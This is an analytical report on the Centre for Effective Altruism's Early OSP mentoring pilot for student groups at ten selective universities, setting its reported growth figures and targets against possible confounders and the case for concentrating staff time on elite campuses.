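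The 2023 budget allows a rough check on the claim that pledges could justify the programmes' costs. Zach and Oscar cite Giving What We Can's estimate that each 10% pledge leads to $15,000 in extra donations over its lifetime. At that value, 84 pledges would match the team's entire budget for the year, and far fewer would match OSP's share. However, only pledges that the groups caused would count, and OSP's own effect would include only those that its mentoring added.

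## What happened when ten universities received more intensive mentoring?

In July 2024, CEA began a more intensive version of OSP, called Early OSP, for groups at ten selective universities: Harvard, Yale, Stanford, MIT, Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago, Pennsylvania, Oxford and Cambridge. Fifteen organisers took part. Early OSP was the first year's offering in CEA's pilot university programme.

CEA had tried to help groups like these before, with mixed results. Its Campus Specialist programme offered people at least two years' employment to build up effective altruism at a highly ranked university. When CEA ended that work in 2022, it published two surveys in which organisers rated various kinds of support out of 7. Full-time organisers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford gave CEA's support an average of 4.2 and other organisations' support 5.1. Organisers of less developed groups gave 4.8 and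 5.4. CEA noted that it had divided its own services into finer categories, which may have lowered their scores. It also found that weekly remote management calls had helped less than it hoped, and it worried that its presence discouraged others from experimenting.

It is a little surprising, then, that CEA returned to these universities with a programme built around regular calls. One difference is that Early OSP also brought organisers together in person. This fits the 2022 surveys, in which organisers generally found retreats more useful than calls with CEA staff.

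### What Early OSP added

Early OSP's mentoring was more intensive than ordinary OSP's. It also started in July, while ordinary OSP started in late August that year, so organisers had much of the summer to prepare. Each organiser's mentor was either a member of CEA's university groups team or another experienced community builder.

In August, organisers met their mentors and planned the semester at a retreat in Boston. CEA also scheduled a workshop for November, after the Boston edition of EA Global, its main conference series. The workshop was on what to offer students who have just finished an introductory fellowship. CEA thought the period after the fellowship often determines whether students stay involved.

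Pijpers and colleagues planned to extend the most successful parts to other groups, and gave the earlier start as an example. CEA seems to have done so. Ordinary OSP's fall 2026 round began on 11 July, more than a month earlier than in 2024.

### The targets for 2026–27

By June 2027, CEA wanted at least ten groups at top universities to match or exceed the strongest groups of the past, such as Stanford's in 2020 and Cambridge's in 2021. In the 2026–27 academic year, each group was to have:

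- at least eight new highly engaged people taking significant action because of effective altruism's principles
- at least 50 students completing an introductory fellowship
- 15 to 20 members attending effective altruism conferences
- a documented process for handing the group over to new organisers.

CEA also wanted at least seven of the ten groups to have good succession plans a year earlier. Student organisers graduate, so a group can collapse within months if nobody is ready to take over.

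A target for highly engaged members might encourage facilitators to push students towards particular conclusions, as Banerjee complained they had at Columbia. CEA wrote that it did not want organisers to "naively optimize" for its targets, and it wanted at least two groups to become models of good reasoning as well as community building. It acknowledged that organisers had sometimes been overzealous, but said groups were now far from that. This is plausible for fall 2024, since two of the ten had received no fellowship applications the year before.

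### The first semester

According to the Centre for Effective Altruism, organisers gave Early OSP a likelihood-to-recommend score of 9.6 in a short survey that September, and the Boston retreat also scored 9.6. Their motivation to do community building rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10 at the retreat.

CEA did not say how many people answered. Even if all 15 participants did, one person answering 4 instead of 10 would lower the average by 0.4, most of the gap between 9.6 and ordinary OSP's 9.1. The rise in motivation is encouraging, but people often leave a retreat enthusiastic, and CEA has not reported whether it lasted into the semester.

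In February 2025, CEA reported that the groups had received an average of 32 applications for their introductory fellowships in fall 2024, up from 14 a year earlier. It noted that it lacked full baseline data but did not say which figures were missing or how it had treated them when calculating the average.

The two groups that started from zero could account for more than a third of the increase. If the averages cover all ten groups and these two reached the new average of 32, they would have supplied 64 of the 180 additional applications. The other eight would have gone from an average of about 17.5 applications to 32, an increase of 83%, which is still large but less than the 129% implied by the overall averages.

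Application numbers also don't show how many people finished a fellowship. Ten groups averaging 32 applications would have had 320 in the fall alone, but Li and colleagues count 113 fellowship graduates in the pilot programme in all of 2024. If both figures cover the same groups, at most 35% of the fall applicants finished a fellowship that year, and the share would be lower if some of the 113 graduated in the spring. Groups may have turned some applicants away, other applicants may have dropped out, and the records may be incomplete.

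### The counts for 2025

Li and colleagues report much larger numbers for the following year. The table again shows growth recalculated from their counts, with growth at groups in CEA's scalable support programme in the final column for comparison.

| Pilot university programme | 2024 | 2025 | Growth | Growth at scalable support groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People attending introductory events | 205 | 638 | 211% | 50% |
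| Graduates of introductory fellowships | 113 | 235 | 108% | 8% |
| Highly engaged members | 36 | 84 | 133% | 38% |

Comparing these figures with CEA's targets requires the number of supported groups in each year. Li and colleagues say only that this number rose, so the 2025 figures may cover more than ten universities.

If there were ten groups in both years, the average number of fellowship graduates per group rose from 11.3 in 2024 to 23.5 in 2025, less than half the target of 50. The average number of highly engaged members rose from 3.6 to 8.4. This may not meet the target of eight new highly engaged members per group, because CEA's count can include the same person in successive years. If all 36 from 2024 were still involved in 2025, only 48 of the 84 were new, or about five per group.

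If the pilot had 15 groups in 2025, they would have averaged about 16 graduates and six highly engaged members each. The pilot would have had to expand from ten groups to 21 for the average number of graduates to stay the same. That much expansion seems unlikely for such an intensive programme, so the typical group probably did grow.

Individual groups can differ widely from the average, though, and CEA wants every group to meet its targets. In February 2026, Zach and Oscar said that CEA had revived several pilot groups, including Stanford's. That June, Reardon's *Building Ideas-First EA* described the groups at Chicago, Berkeley and Yale as thriving. Reardon and a former member of CEA's university groups team had just co-founded NEST, a network to fund and train organisers. He said that many groups on NEST's longer list of universities had only one to three committed members, who did not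 find their groups especially rewarding, and that some universities on the list had no group.

NEST was particularly looking for people at 13 universities or groups of colleges, including Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Columbia. This suggests that success was uneven after two years of intensive support, but it doesn't show that the groups at those four were weak. NEST had a reason to emphasise unmet need, and a revived group can still use more help.

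CEA does not appear to have published any results for 2026, and the main targets are for the academic year ending in June 2027.

### Would the groups have grown anyway?

Early OSP plausibly helped. Organisers who plan over the summer can start advertising as soon as students arrive, so we would expect applications to rise first. But the evidence is a before-and-after comparison of ten chosen groups, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the mentoring.

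The biggest problem is that the groups differed in other ways between the two years. CEA said in *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program* (2026) that the impact of a professional city or national group depends strongly on the quality of its leadership. The same is presumably true of student groups, whose leaders change often. Early OSP required each university to have at least one organiser willing to start work in July. Perhaps not all ten groups had such an organiser in 2023, and finding one might have produced much of the growth even without a mentor.

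The groups were also likely to improve somewhat whether or not the mentoring worked, because they started from a low point. CEA's examples of outstanding groups date from 2020 and 2021, and a group with no applications can't receive fewer.

A wider recovery in effective altruism explains less of the pilot groups' growth. Their applications more than doubled in 2024, when engagement with most of CEA's programmes was still declining. Engagement recovered in 2025, but the number of fellowship graduates at other supported groups rose by only 8%. This is some evidence that something particular to the pilot groups caused their growth. The evidence would be stronger if the comparison groups were at similarly selective universities, and if we knew how many groups each total covered.

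CEA may also have become better at counting group members. Its records for fall 2023 were incomplete, and more staff working closely with a few groups would probably notice more of their members. If the 2024 totals missed people, the growth would look larger than it was. But Early OSP was already running for the second half of 2024, so comparing 2024 with 2025 could understate its full effect.

Even if the whole programme caused the growth, mentoring might not have been the important part. Organisers received earlier and more intensive mentoring along with a retreat, a workshop and more attention from CEA's staff. An organiser who met organisers from nine other groups in Boston might have gained more from them than from a mentor.

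### Should these universities get more help than others?

CEA justifies the pilot by arguing that places like Harvard and Oxford produce an unusually high concentration of influential leaders, thinkers and philanthropists. One objection is that most talented people study elsewhere. All ten universities are in the United States or Britain, while ordinary OSP reached groups in 25 countries that fall. Focusing on so few places could also give the movement a narrow set of future leaders.

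Pijpers, who led the university groups team at the time, made the main objection in the team's 2023 review and repeated it in a personal comment on the Centre for Effective Altruism's update. He added that many talented and altruistic people never get the chance to act on their motivations because of poverty, poor education or a lack of opportunities, and he thought other effective altruism projects were better placed to address that. He also said it made him sad that a small part of the population had such outsized opportunities to shape the world.

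His reply was about how the team should use its next hour of work. A few people do have outsized influence, and he thought it was worth trying to interest them in using it well. He felt more comfortable doing this now that support for other groups was firmly in place. The team would also look for parts of the pilot that could help groups elsewhere, and he said this made the pilot different from CEA's past work with top universities.

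This is a reasonable answer to the claim that most talent is elsewhere, because the number of talented people at other universities doesn't determine where extra staff time would achieve the most. But that number does make it important how the team divides its time. Pijpers estimated that between May and October 2024 the team spent about 20% of its time supporting the pilot universities and at least 30% on broad support. If we divide these shares by the ten pilot groups and the 66 groups in ordinary OSP's fall round, each pilot group received about four times as much staff time as each ordinary group. The true ratio would be lower if broad support took more than 30%, and higher if much of that support went to groups outside OSP.

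Other groups lost some support, partly because of the pilot. In December 2024, CEA's Uni Groups Team announced in *Uni Groups Team’s Quick takes* that it would not run its usual winter retreat for organisers or its next summer internship. The team had fewer than three full-time-equivalent staff and wanted to recruit someone to lead the pilot work. It also wanted time for ordinary OSP, grantmaking and possible new programmes for many groups.

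CEA advertised the lead's job at up to $128,143 a year in the United States, or nearly $13,000 for each of the ten groups. Kennan McClung became strategy lead for the pilot universities, according to his CEA staff profile (*Kennan McClung*). He had previously expanded the student programme at One for the World, where students pledge donations to charities that GiveWell recommends.

CEA seems to have shifted further towards selective universities since then. In late November 2026, its *Meet the team* page listed four people under Groups. McClung leads the Groups team and the pilot programme, a second person develops support for top university groups, and a third supports university groups generally, including through OSP. Pijpers, who had hoped in 2024 to spend more of his time on broad support, now works across several teams.

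Whether this is a good use of staff depends largely on what the students do later. In 2025, the pilot groups had about 36 highly engaged members for every 100 fellowship graduates, compared with about 39 at scalable support groups. The comparison is rough, since those members need not have completed a fellowship that year, but it provides no evidence that students at the selective universities are more likely to become highly engaged. CEA therefore has to argue that they go on to have more influence. Li and colleagues' count of people in high-impact jobs does not show how many came from the pilot universities.
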